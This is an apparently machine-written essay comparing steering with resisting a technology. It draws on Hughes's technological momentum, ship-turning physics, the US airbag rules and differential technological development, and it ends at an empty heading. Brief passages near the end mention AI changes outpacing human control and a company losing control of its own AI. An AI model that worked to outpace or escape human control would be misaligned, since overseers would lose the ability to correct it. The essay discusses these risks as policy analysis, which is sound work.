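# Rudder versus rowing: does steering a technology early give more leverage than resisting it?

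## What does it mean to steer a technology instead of resisting it?

Steering a technology means trying to change its form, the order in which its parts arrive, or how people use it. Resisting one means trying to stop it, ban it or slow it down. People with little power over a fast-moving technology often hear that they should steer, and start early, because opposition will fail and early influence will last. This advice is a claim about leverage, which is how much the outcome changes per unit of effort. The same choice has come up over electricity, nuclear power and genetic engineering, and now comes up most often over artificial intelligence.

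The best-known recent version is about AI. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability*: "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." Amodei called the progress of the underlying technology "inexorable" but said that people could still change the order in which developers build things, the applications they choose, and the details of how they roll the technology out to society. In January 2026 he still held that AI could not be stopped, calling the passage to very powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable", as Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

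Amodei's main example of steering in 2025 was getting interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model, to mature before models became overwhelmingly powerful. He expected a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, but thought that AI equal to a country of geniuses could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. So he asked for more researchers, rules that make companies disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips to China. With the controls, democracies might gain a lead of a year or two and could use part of it to work on interpretability before developing more powerful AI.

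That last proposal involves a lot of slowing down, first of China and then of the leaders themselves. Someone might still be able to delay a technology that nobody can stop. But steering and resisting then overlap more than the bus comparison implies, because anyone who wants one thing to arrive before another can either speed up the first or delay the second.

### The ship and the current

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, offered a fuller picture in 2021 in *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*, a post on the blog Cold Takes. Karnofsky imagined the world as a ship and described five ways of trying to make life better for the people aboard:

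- Rowing helps the ship reach its current destination faster. In the world, this means advancing science, technology and economic growth.
- Steering takes the ship to a better destination, by anticipating things such as climate change or advanced AI and acting on them beforehand.
- Anchoring holds the ship in place. Its supporters want to prevent change, or to bring back the world of a generation or two ago.
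- Equity means fairer relations between the people on board.
- Mutiny challenges the ship's whole purpose and who commands it.

"Rowing" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. Karnofsky's rowers want the ship to go faster, and his examples include venture capitalists and funders of science. When people contrast the rudder with rowing in arguments about technology, they usually mean rowing against the current, which is hard work that leaves the boat roughly where it was. Karnofsky's closest equivalent is anchoring.

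Even that match is loose. Anchoring is a general taste for keeping things as they are, while a person can oppose one technology and want faster progress in all the others. The difference matters for one of the reasons Cold Takes gives against anchoring, which is that the world will go on changing very fast for decades whatever anyone does, so people who ask for stability are asking for something they can't have. That may well be true of change in general. It doesn't follow that nobody can stop a particular reactor design or a particular use of gene editing. Karnofsky also had some sympathy for a mild form of anchoring, in which changes come gradually so that people can correct course as they go, and this sounds more like a help to steering than a rival to it. (He favoured steering himself, while calling its track record unimpressive.)

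The two images also differ in where the motion comes from. Karnofsky's ship moves because its crew rows, and the crew can stop rowing, whereas a current flows whether or not anyone agrees to it. How much resistance can achieve depends heavily on whether a technology is more like the ship or the current.

### Where the current comes from

The historian Thomas Hughes used the word "momentum" for a technology's tendency to keep developing in the same way because money, skills, institutions and users have gathered around it. *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems* (Shields, 2007) follows the idea through twenty-five years of Hughes's writing.

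The idea began in 1969, when Hughes tried to explain why the German chemical firm Farben worked so willingly with the Nazi government. During the First World War, chemists and engineers at BASF, later part of Farben, had mastered the Haber-Bosch process, and afterwards they looked for new uses for what they had learned, including making gasoline from coal. Farben's plant at Leuna was producing 70,000 tons a year by late 1929 and 100,000 by 1931, but the Depression ruined the market. In December 1933 the firm signed a contract to supply the new regime with synthetic gasoline. Hughes argued that the firm's stake in the plant and the process had helped push it towards the deal, though he did not rule out that some of its officials had also conspired with the Nazis.

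As Shields notes, this first version made momentum look like a force that the company could neither understand nor control, and Hughes later backed away from it. In *Networks of Power*, his 1983 history of electrification, momentum belongs to a whole system, which includes companies, government agencies and engineering schools as well as machines. By 1987 he was insisting that such systems "do not become autonomous; they acquire momentum". In 1994 he argued that society mostly shapes a system while it is young, and that the system does more to shape society once it matures. His example was EBASCO, an American holding company for electric utilities. Its surroundings shaped it at first, but it later shaped them, and by the 1920s only something on the scale of the Great Depression could break its power.

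Electricity supply in Britain illustrates the early stage of this process. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991), Hughes described how Parliament, from 1882 on, passed laws that confined electricity supply to parishes, counties and other old units of local government. Early in the twentieth century, greater London had 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations, 49 types of supply system and 10 different frequencies, while Chicago had a single consolidated system. Hughes attributed the difference to politics, since British physics and engineering were as good as anyone's. As a result, electricity in London was expensive and Londoners used little of it.

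All this supports the advice to act early fairly well, but it supports the advice to steer much less. Hughes's momentum has a direction as well as a size, and in 1983 he called it a conservative force because it keeps a system on its existing line of development. *Momentum*, an undated essay on the concept, adds that the cost of changing direction is often very high. In a mid-1980s interview, American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, Hughes said that there are "few radical shifts and swerves in technology". If so, people who arrive late will find it hard both to turn a system and to stop it.

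The evidence is also thinner than the fame of the idea suggests. Shields could find only two histories in which Hughes worked the concept through in detail, one on German synthetic gasoline and one on electric power. Hughes himself said that momentum "is not irresistible", and pointed to carmakers, who had to respond to demands for higher mileage and lower pollution long after the car had remade American cities. Hughes's sequence of phases runs from invention through growth to momentum and a settled style. In *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018) add that people then tend to rearrange mature systems, fight over who controls them, and sometimes let them decline, as happened to electric streetcars in the United States and coal in the United Kingdom. Hughes thought it took something like a war to disrupt a mature system, but Sovacool and colleagues cite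 the historian Richard Hirsh, who found that social and regulatory movements can do it when technical change helps them along.

### Five premises

With momentum in hand, the argument for steering early comes down to five premises:

1. The actor cannot stop the technology.
2. The actor can change the technology's direction for less effort than its speed.
3. Early changes persist.
4. The actor can tell in time which direction is better.
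5. Taking part does not speed the technology up, or change the actor's own aims, enough to cancel the gain.

The premise that a technology can't be stopped is about a particular actor, but people often treat it as true of everyone. A charity with ten employees plainly can't stop AI. Whether the governments of the largest economies could do it together is a separate question, and the word "inexorable" blurs the two. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, that technology may not drive history but that influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". For example, if every government that would have to join a ban assumes a ban is impossible, there won't be one. Resistance can also be worth the effort without stopping a technology,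 because a delay of five years may be valuable. So even if the premise is true, it doesn't rule out resistance.

Comparing the effort of steering a technology with the effort of slowing it requires a common measure of what each achieves. A small change of direction may take very little effort and also matter very little. Leverage depends on the size and value of the change, the effort it takes, and its counterfactual effect, meaning the difference an action makes compared with what would have happened without it. In the case of fuel economy, Shields reports that Hughes also credited gasoline shortages with altering the design of cars, so the people who demanded higher mileage can claim credit for only part of the change.

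A lasting effect is useful only to an actor who has picked the right direction. The British laws had a large and lasting effect on electricity, and many engineers at the time thought it was a bad one, though defenders of local government may have thought the tradeoff worthwhile. The time when a choice is most likely to last is also likely to be when people know least about its consequences. *Momentum* suggests that countries that industrialise late can partly avoid this problem by studying what happened elsewhere while their own systems are still young. Its example is the French car industry, which began with small numbers of luxury and racing cars and grew until about 20% of the economy was involved in motoring. A planner in a country with few cars could look at France and decide differently, but nobody has such an example to study when a technology is new everywhere.

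The premise about taking part matters most for insiders, because steering a technology from inside an industry usually means helping to build it. Anthropic develops leading AI models as well as studying them, and Amodei wrote that it would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, partly in industries that need explanations for decisions. He told competitors who disliked the prospect to invest more in interpretability themselves. If they do, the field will understand its models better, which is the goal. But companies can probably also sell those models to banks and mortgage lenders that would not have bought them before, and the extra revenue may pay for faster development. Whether the gain in understanding outweighs the effect of faster development is an empirical question, and insiders have obvious reasons to favor the answer that justifies their work.

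### Four strategies

Of the five premises, only persistence gives a reason to hurry, and it has nothing in particular to do with steering. If early decisions last, then an early ban may last as well as an early design standard. Whether to steer or resist is one choice and whether to act early or late is another, which makes four strategies:

| | Early, while the system is young | Late, once it has momentum |
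|---|---|---|
| **Steer** | Work to understand AI models before they become very powerful | Demands that an established car industry raise mileage and cut pollution |
| **Resist** | British local governments' rejection of large regional electricity systems | Opposition to new American nuclear plants after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island |

Some of these examples could be classified differently. Amodei's proposal in April 2025 was early relative to the systems he feared but rather late relative to the AI industry, which already had a great deal of money and talent behind it. The British case depends on what counts as the technology. Hughes told American Heritage that the British had for many years protected their local governments by rejecting large, interregional systems. That was resistance if the technology is the regional power system, and it worked for a long time, but it was steering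 if the technology is electricity, which the British accepted in a different form. Almost any ban on one version of a technology will look like steering if the technology is defined more broadly. To compare the two strategies fairly, researchers have to define the technology before they look at the results, because otherwise they could count every success as steering and every failure as resistance.

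The usual comparison also changes timing and approach together. It sets an early success at steering, such as a standard that engineers agreed on before the market grew, against protesters who turned up when the plants were already running. The gap between them combines the gap between early and late steering, which is an effect of timing, with the gap between late steering and late resistance, which is an effect of approach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit of effort produces six units of change early and two units late, whichever approach the actor takes. Early steering then beats late resistance by three to one, entirely because of timing.

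The real numbers are surely less tidy, and momentum may hurt one approach more than the other. If it does, the advantage of steering will depend on the date. Finding out would require comparing steering with resistance to the same technology at about the same stage, but there are few such pairs in history. Insiders tend to hear about a technology first and can adjust it, while the public often hears about it when a plant is going up nearby, and by then objecting may be its only option. Early steering and late resistance would therefore dominate the record even if the two approaches worked equally well.

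## Why might changing direction cost less than stopping?

The second premise is that changing a technology's direction takes less effort than changing its speed. People usually defend it by comparing the technology to a heavy ship, which a small crew can turn but can't stop. When we put numbers on this comparison, steering has a smaller advantage than one might expect.

### The ship in numbers

The numbers in this example are only illustrative, since nobody has measured a technology's equivalent of mass. A ship of mass m is moving at speed v towards rocks 100 km ahead, with no drag from the water. Its momentum is mv. If we measure effort as impulse, which is force multiplied by the time it acts, stopping the ship takes an impulse of mv.

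Turning a ship takes less impulse than stopping it, if the turn is small. Two arrows of length mv, starting from the same point with an angle θ between them, represent the ship's momentum before and after the turn. The impulse is the distance between their tips, 2mv sin(θ/2). For a 10-degree turn that is about 0.17mv, roughly a sixth of the impulse needed to stop, and over the next 100 km the turn moves the ship about 17 km sideways. The same impulse applied directly against the ship's motion cuts its speed by 17% and makes the voyage take about 21% longer, but the ship still hits any rocks on its course.

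| What the crew does | Distance left | Impulse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns 10 degrees | 100 km | 0.17mv | Misses the rocks by about 17 km |
| Pushes head-on | 100 km | 0.17mv | Hits the rocks, 21% later |
| Turns 20 degrees | 50 km | 0.35mv | Misses the rocks by about 17 km |
| Turns 60 degrees | 20 km | 1.00mv | Misses the rocks by about 17 km |
| Stops | Any | 1.00mv | Never reaches the rocks |

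Turning the ship takes as much effort as slowing it, because a sideways push and a backward push of the same size change its velocity by the same amount. By the time the ship would have struck, the sideways push has moved it about 17 km to the side of where it would have been, and the backward push has left it about 17 km behind. Steering is better only if being 17 km to the side is worth much more than being 17 km behind. The comparison therefore assumes that a nearby heading is much better than the present one and that extra time is worth little.

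The advantage also shrinks as the ship gets closer to the rocks. For small angles, the impulse needed to steer clear is roughly mv times the sideways distance divided by the distance left, so a crew that waits until it has covered half the distance needs about twice as much. With 20 km left, missing the rocks by the same margin takes as much impulse as stopping. The impulse needed to stop doesn't change as the ship approaches, but a real technology usually gains momentum as it grows, which would increase the impulse needed for both.

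Large turns require a large change in velocity at any distance. A 60-degree turn requires as much as a stop, and reversing course requires twice as much. The same formula applies to tilting a satellite's circular orbit, and mission planners mostly avoid large changes in tilt by launching as close as they can to the tilt they want.

Real ships do better than this because a rudder uses the flow of water past the hull. Under the International Maritime Organization's *Standards for ship manoeuvrability*, written for large ships built from 2004 on, a ship that puts its rudder over by 10 degrees should change its heading by 10 degrees within 2.5 ship lengths. Stopping with the engines full astern may take up to 15 lengths, or 20 for the heaviest ships. For a ship 200 metres long, that means up to 500 metres to begin a turn and 3 to 4 km to stop. At full rudder, the ship should face the opposite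 way within 5 lengths, measured across its original course, although in the impulse calculation reversing takes twice as much impulse as stopping. These distances are limits, so many ships presumably turn and stop in less.

But the officer on the bridge already controls the rudder. For someone pushing on the hull from a rowing boat, only the impulse figures apply, and people with little power over a technology are usually more like the person in the rowing boat.

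The best-known use of the rudder as an image for what small actors can do comes from the designer Buckminster Fuller. In a 1972 interview, he compared the individual to a trim tab, a small flap on the trailing edge of a rudder. The tab sits far from the rudder's hinge, so a small force on it has a long lever arm. When the tab moves one way, the water pushes the rudder the other way, and the rudder turns the ship. The Buckminster Fuller Institute's *Systems Change* interprets this as influencing the pilot, the navigator and the people who choose the destination.

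The trim tab is sound as a mechanism, but it works only because someone has attached it to the rudder. An adviser whom the head of a company listens to may be in that position, but most people who care about a technology aren't. The tab also multiplies anyone's force equally, including that of a lobbyist who wants to turn the ship the other way. Fuller didn't think the approach would always work. The Buckminster Fuller Institute adds that some systems can't be adjusted and have to be replaced.

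### When every heading meets the rocks

If a reef lies across every course the ship can reach, a 10-degree turn only changes where the ship hits it. The 17% cut in speed at least gives the crew more time, and a full stop saves the ship. So anyone trying to influence a technology has to ask whether a good alternative lies close to its present path. Economists have studied a version of this question for energy.

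*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy that makes its goods from a clean input and a dirty one. Scientists choose which of the two to improve. They are drawn to the larger market and build on earlier inventions, so if the dirty technology starts ahead and nobody intervenes, they keep improving it until the environment collapses. Whether a government can cheaply redirect them to the clean technology depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily producers swap one input for the other when relative prices change. The inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements, which producers need together, if it is below 1.

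- If the inputs are close substitutes, a temporary tax on the dirty input or a temporary subsidy for clean research is enough. Once the clean technology is good enough, scientists go on improving it without further help, and long-run growth suffers little or not at all.
- If they are weak substitutes, the government has to keep intervening permanently.
- If they are complements, the only way to avoid disaster is to end long-run growth.

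Renewable power that people can store and transport would be a close substitute for power from fossil fuels, while permanently cutting energy use by accepting less effective transport would be a poor one. Acemoglu and colleagues consider close substitution the realistic case for energy. In that case, they find that waiting increases the dirty technology's lead over the clean one and leads to a longer period of slow growth later.

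The model supports steering, with two reservations. First, it assumes a government that can tax a whole economy and already knows which input is dirty, so we can learn little from it about what a charity or a single engineer can achieve. Second, the best policy in the model is only partly steering. It combines research subsidies, which change the direction of invention, with a carbon tax, which reduces use of the dirty input now. Using the tax for both purposes would distort the economy more than necessary, but dropping it would also be worse than combining the two.

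Slowing down can also help more than the ship comparison suggests. Suppose there is clear water on one side of the rocks, but the crew doesn't know which side, so it has only an even chance of turning the right way. At 20 km an hour the ship reaches the rocks in five hours, and the head-on push stretches this to just over six. If a chart arrives after five and a half hours, the faster ship has already sunk, but the slower one still has 9 km of water in front of it, and a 200-metre vessel that meets the IMO's limits can stop in less than half of that. But if the chart arrives after two hours, the crew could have kept its speed and turned then. So a small delay helps only when the missing knowledge is due at about the right time, while a long delay is more likely to help but takes much more effort.

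Amodei proposes using a lead over China to work on interpretability, betting that the extra time would give a better idea of where to steer. Karnofsky's defence of steering also depends on having enough foresight. In Cold Takes, he blamed steering's weak record on the fact that people in the past were often "out on the open sea", where they could see little of what lay ahead, and he thought that climate change and advanced AI were now visible enough to steer around. He may be right, but people can see a danger clearly and still not know which direction would avoid it.

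### Pulling the rope sideways

A ship is hard to stop because it's heavy, but in politics much of the resistance comes from other people. The economist Robin Hanson used this point in his 2007 Overcoming Bias post *Policy Tug-O-War* to argue for a different kind of steering that takes little effort. He pictured all possible policies as a space with thousands or millions of dimensions, of which political debate uses only a few, such as how much to tax and regulate. He cited the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who found that a single dimension accounts for 85% of the variation in votes in the US Congress. Hanson compared debate along these few dimensions to a tug-of-war in which two crowds are already pulling as hard as they can.

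Hanson compared policy debates to a tug-of-war and advised pulling the rope sideways, because "few will bother to resist such pulls". Few people will have considered the sideways directions either, so someone who does has a better chance of finding an improvement. A newcomer to the main question has little reason to think they know better than everyone already pulling. On taxes, for example, Hanson suggested setting aside the overall rate and the share that the rich pay, and asking whether this year's tax should depend on last year's income, or whether the state should tax height.

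These examples also show that it is harder to attract support, or even attention, for a sideways proposal. Hanson limited the advice to people who are secure enough to say what they like and who can find an audience. He conceded that listeners would try to translate a sideways proposal into a position for or against higher taxes, and would suspect disloyalty if they couldn't. A proposal with no opponents has often just gone unnoticed, and if it needs a majority, it still has to get one.

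*Pulling the Rope Sideways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a real tug of war between two teams of six. The teams held each other for at least five to ten seconds. Adding a thirteenth person to the weaker team seemed to be enough to tip the balance, although nobody played the game to the end. When the thirteenth person instead pulled sideways from the middle, the rope bent a little and the teams stayed where they were. The post describes the sideways pull as having about the same effect as pulling in one of the usual directions.

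A commenter on *Pulling the Rope Sideways* freed a stuck car by tying a rope tightly between the car and a tree and pulling the middle of it sideways. A nearly straight rope multiplies a sideways pull. If each half is 2 degrees off the straight line, a pull of 100 newtons puts about 1,400 newtons on the car, though the car moves only a short way before the rope needs tightening again. This example proves nothing about politics, where opponents can react to a pull and the tree cannot. Another commenter argued that in politics the advantage comes from those reactions. When one side recruits, the other side sees it and recruits as well, so extra effort along the rope partly cancels out, whereas nobody is organised to answer a sideways pull.

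If that's right, the advantage should last only until someone has a reason to organise against the change. In one comment's example, a person joins a campaign for higher property taxes and proposes putting the whole increase on land. The owners of empty downtown lots would then organise to stop it.

### What happens when steering costs money

Airbag rules for American carmakers are a good test because they leave cars on the road and change only how companies build them. Justice Byron White recounted their history in the US Supreme Court's ruling in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). In 1969 the Department of Transportation proposed requiring carmakers to install "passive restraints", meaning airbags or seatbelts that fasten themselves. Over about 60 official notices, the government imposed the requirement, amended it, rescinded it, imposed it again and rescinded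 it again.

Some of the opposition came from drivers. Many carmakers met an interim version of the rule with a device that kept the car from starting until people had buckled up, and it was so unpopular that Congress banned any such requirement in 1974. In 1976 Transportation Secretary William Coleman found passive restraints feasible and affordable but suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist it. His successor restored it within months. In 1981 a new secretary reopened the question, citing the car industry's economic troubles, and the road safety agency dropped the rule. The agency had estimated in 1977 that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. It put the cost of carrying out the requirement at about $1 billion.

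*Supreme Court Decision*, a column by the campaigner Ralph Nader, quotes White's opinion that for nearly a decade the car industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag and lost". But the rule let companies choose between airbags and automatic belts, which gave them another way to avoid airbags. In 1977 the agency expected airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981 the companies planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars, mostly belts that owners could detach and leave unused. The agency had approved the detachable design at a manufacturer's request, and it then gave the likely failure of these belts as its reason for scrapping the whole requirement.

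So steering meets opposition once it costs someone money, and companies can comply with a rule while defeating most of its purpose. Steering may still meet less opposition than a ban would. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an industry earns $10 billion a year. It has reason to spend up to $10 billion a year to defeat a ban, but no more than $1 billion a year to defeat a rule that costs it that much. Companies don't calculate this precisely, and a company may fight a cheap rule because it fears that more will follow. But if opposition grows roughly with cost, the advantage Hanson describes is largest for changes that cost the industry almost nothing, and it shrinks as the changes become more demanding. Cheap changes are worth looking for because some of them matter a great deal.

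### When one vote is enough

The ship comparison also assumes that effects are proportional to effort. This is the main objection to using it to argue against resistance, which can have threshold effects. When a project needs five votes on a board of nine, an opponent who changes one member's mind stops it if it had exactly five votes, but doesn't affect the outcome if it had eight.

The airbag case had several such chokepoints. Coleman suspended a national requirement on his own authority. After the agency dropped the rule in 1981, State Farm and an association of insurers sued, and the Supreme Court unanimously held that the decision was arbitrary because the agency hadn't considered requiring airbags alone. The justices split five to four on whether the agency had also dismissed automatic belts too quickly, so a single vote decided that point. The insurers used the courts to defend a steering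 rule, which shows that chokepoints can serve people who want to steer a technology as well as those who oppose it. Decisions made at chokepoints aren't necessarily final. Coleman's suspension lasted less than a year, and the Court's ruling required the agency to reconsider but didn't order it to put airbags in cars.

A lone opponent's leverage depends on the chance of being decisive. In the ship example, someone with a one-in-five chance of stopping the ship outright removes 0.2mv on average, slightly more than the 0.17mv removed by a steady head-on push. More importantly, trying to stop the ship saves it one time in five, while the steady push always leaves it on the rocks. A 10-degree turn is still better if there is clear water to the side. If there isn't, only the attempt to stop the ship can save it. That attempt requires finding a real chokepoint, because a project that loses in one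 court or country may move to another.

Whether chokepoints favour resistance also depends on what happens when nobody acts. Suppose five separate bodies must approve a new plant, and each says yes 80% of the time, independently of the others. All five approve only about a third of the time, so opponents, who need just one refusal, have a good chance of stopping the plant. But if people can build a technology without asking permission, opponents need a new law to ban it, and if that law has to pass five bodies, any one of them can block the ban.

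## What can be steered if the technology will be built anyway?

When people can build a technology without asking permission, a ban in one country may only move the work to another. Some writers go further and argue that people will eventually build nearly everything that is possible. If they are right, we can influence only the order and form of inventions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the best-known version, the technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It states that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development doesn't effectively cease. Bostrom compared research to pouring sand into a large box. Where people pour determines which piles rise first, but if they keep pouring, the sand fills the whole box.

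The conjecture is weaker than the claim that nobody can stop a technology. It concerns basic capabilities, such as flight, and leaves open which machines people use to fly. It also allows that people may obtain a capability and never use it. Bostrom acknowledged that the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be too difficult to develop even with endless research, or people might continue research but never develop something they could have.

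The conjecture also gives no dates. Anders Sandberg, a former colleague of Bostrom's, illustrates this in *Differential Technology Development* (2024) with Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator. Babbage conceived it in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991, although Sandberg notes that the workshops of Babbage's day could probably have made the parts precisely enough. So a capability can arrive "eventually" and still be some 170 years late, long after everyone alive at its conception has died. Because no finite delay can refute the conjecture, it doesn't help anyone decide whether resisting a technology for the next thirty years is worth the effort.

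The conjecture does give a reason to care about the order in which technologies arrive. If a dangerous capability and a defence against it will both arrive, people can still influence how long the world has the danger without the defence. This assumes that a defence is possible, which the conjecture doesn't imply. Sandberg imagines a history in which people invented vaccines before long sea voyages and so prevented the pandemics that devastated the New World. In another, rockets came before nuclear weapons, and settlements on other planets made nuclear extinction less likely. It's not obvious that either history would have gone better than ours, because sailors with a vaccine might not have shared it, and governments that already had rockets could have put the first nuclear warheads on them immediately.

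### How much of the order is open?

In 2022 the economist Matt Clancy reviewed the arguments about whether technologies are inevitable. He borrowed a thought experiment from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who asked whether life would evolve the same way if its history started over. Clancy concluded that path dependence in technology, meaning that the outcome depends on earlier events, is probably quite strong but has limits. People can probably have a big effect on the timing, sequence and details of inventions, but major technological paradigms tend to appear eventually in some form.

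The argument that technology could have developed differently starts from the large number of things people could invent. Clancy's *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes a 1998 model by the economist Martin Weitzman in which each new idea combines two older ones, much as Thomas Edison tried combining thousands of materials with the rest of his light bulb. Ten ideas make 45 possible pairs and a thousand make 499,500, so inventors try only a small share. Clancy thinks they search rather haphazardly, and a few inventions get an early lead, often by accident, which then grows.

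On the other hand, most combinations may be useless, and the useful ones may be so few that different searches find the same ones. Scientists can reach the same facts of nature by many routes, and inventors can look ahead, which evolution can't. The writer Kevin Kelly gives examples of simultaneous invention in *Progression of the Inevitable*, crediting five people with the electric telegraph and four with photography.

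These cases are weaker evidence of inevitability than they look. The telegraph's inventors had much the same physics and the same batteries, so their inventing it at about the same time shows that it was within reach then, but not that every possible history leads to it. Civilisations that developed apart are a better test. After about 10,000 years of separation, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had intensive agriculture, hierarchical states and monumental architecture. These similarities fit Clancy's view of broad paradigms but are little evidence about details.

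The timing of inventions seems to be much less fixed. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* describes a timeline of more than 1,550 technologies and the links between them. An invention can't come before its prerequisites, but it can come long after them. People have had water clocks for at least 3,500 years and blown glass for about 2,000, yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338. Forecasts of imminent arrival can also fail badly. Karpf's *The myth of technological inevitability* describes a February 2001 magazine cover story predicting that someone would clone a human within 12 months. Nobody has credibly reported doing so since. A believer in the conjecture can answer that it will happen one day, but the 25-year delay matters more to policymakers.

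### Differential technological development

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom had also thought it probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and extremely difficult to enforce a ban perfectly when the technology needs no rare materials or large factories. Imperfect enforcement might be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but with self-replicating nanoscale machines, a single breach could end humanity. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", which meant delaying dangerous technologies and accelerating beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, that would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while holding back biological weapons for as long as possible.

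Bostrom applied the idea to AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Wen (2024), in *Differential technology development*, quotes the reasoning behind it, that a technology's effects depend on who develops it, when and in what context. The philosopher Toby Ord emphasized acceleration in *The Precipice* (2020). He wrote that preventing a risky technology may be too difficult, but that speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones may still reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

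Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned this into advice for research funders, regulators and companies. They recommend looking across a portfolio of technologies for changes in relative timing that would reduce a specific risk. This requires anticipating what a technology will do and changing when it arrives, and they think both are sometimes possible. In *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, a summary of the paper, they divide the relevant technologies into four kinds.

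| Kind | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Causes gradual harm or could cause a catastrophe | Coal power without carbon capture |
| Safety | Modifies a risky technology to reduce the harm | Carbon capture at power plants |
| Defensive | Reduces the harm without modifying the risky technology | Vaccines against engineered viruses |
| Substitute | Provides similar benefits with less risk | Solar power |

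The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), keeps the approach under a new name.

### Delaying the danger or advancing the defence

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous capability arrives in 2030, a complete defence arrives in 2036, and each year in between has a 5% chance of a catastrophe. The chance of getting through all six years without one is 0.95 to the sixth power, or 73.5%, which leaves a 26.5% chance of catastrophe.

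| Plan | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Years exposed | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2030 | 2036 | 6 | 26.5% |
| Delay the danger by two years | 2032 | 2036 | 4 | 18.5% |
| Advance the defence by two years | 2030 | 2034 | 4 | 18.5% |
| Do both | 2032 | 2034 | 2 | 9.8% |
| Delay everything by two years | 2032 | 2038 | 6 | 26.5% |

Delaying the danger by a year reduces the risk as much as having the defence a year earlier, because the risk here depends only on how many years the danger exists without the defence. This holds if the yearly risk is constant and neither date affects the other. The option that takes fewer resources then has more leverage.

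If the yearly risk changes over time, the two plans give different results. Suppose it is 2% in 2030 and rises by two points a year, to 12% in 2035, because the necessary equipment keeps getting cheaper. Advancing the defence then removes the two riskiest years and leaves an 18.6% chance of catastrophe, while delaying the danger removes the two least risky years and leaves a 31.5% chance. If the risk instead falls over time because governments become better prepared, delay reduces the chance of catastrophe more.

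Delay also achieves less if researchers need access to the dangerous technology to develop the defence. In the extreme case, shown in the last row of the table, delaying the technology by two years delays the defence by two years as well. Unlike advancing the defence, delay also postpones any benefits of the technology.

Some dangers come all at once, when a technology first arrives. Shortening the gap between the danger and the defence then helps only if the defence is ready when the technology arrives, although delay still helps if safety research gradually lowers the one-off risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) considers AI probably the largest risk of this kind, so an extra year of preparation might reduce the total risk. But it expects diminishing returns from AI safety research. At some point, another year of research would remove less risk than the delay added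 by giving people more time to build other dangerous technologies, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. On that reasoning, a delay of centuries would probably be a mistake.

The cost of bringing a defence forward by two years varies enormously. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each brought their technology forward by at least a decade, but both projects used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. A small funder is likely to do better in a neglected field, because researchers learn the most from the first studies.

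A defence helps only once people use it, which may be long after someone invents it. The United States began putting code locks on its nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Sandberg reports that the military resented them, that implementation lagged for years, and that officers may have deliberately set the codes to zeros. Software has a similar problem. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), operators of critical infrastructure sometimes leave known flaws unpatched for years or decades because they can't interrupt the system or because the developer has gone out of business.

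### Can defences keep up?

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that attackers have large advantages in infrastructure and in biology, where a pathogen can multiply before anyone has a cure. It recommends spreading a dual-use technology widely if it favours defence, and restricting it if it favours offence and could cause a catastrophe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology at all, because it would have to work in every field that matters.

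If no defence is possible, the second date in the worked example never arrives. At a risk of 5% a year, the average wait for a catastrophe is 20 years, and delaying the danger by two years adds only two years to that wait. Only keeping people from building or using the technology would help, and the completion conjecture is most worrying in this case.

Where defence is possible, small differences in speed can matter a lot. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models attackers who have to get past a series of defences before anyone detects them. Suppose there are ten defences and the attackers have an even chance of beating each one in time. One attempt in 1,024 then succeeds. If the defenders double their relative speed, the attackers' chance at each defence falls to a third, and one attempt in 59,049 succeeds. If the attackers double theirs instead, about one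 in 58 succeeds. This example simplifies the race, but it shows why funding even a modest speed-up might be worthwhile. The paper makes no firm prediction about which side AI will help more, since many tactics on both sides are already fast.

Another model suggests that slowing all of science could be counterproductive. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), large organisations use the newest capabilities for protection, while small groups that might misuse science lag behind. With a 20-year lag, the large organisations have about 1.5 times the capability of the small groups if growth is 2% a year, and about 2.2 times if it is 4%. If AI closes half the gap, the ratios fall to roughly 1.2 and 1.4, so faster science still helps, but less. The model suits terrorism better than a large company losing control of its own AI, because it assumes that large organisations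 are the defenders.

Counting years can also mislead. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) considers what happens when major changes in AI reach the public faster than people can assess and respond to them. This can happen without AI outgrowing its safeguards, because the changes may add little capability or existing restrictions may already cover them. People can keep the gap between capability and control from widening by slowing the growth of capability as well as by speeding up work on control.

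### When protective work is also dangerous

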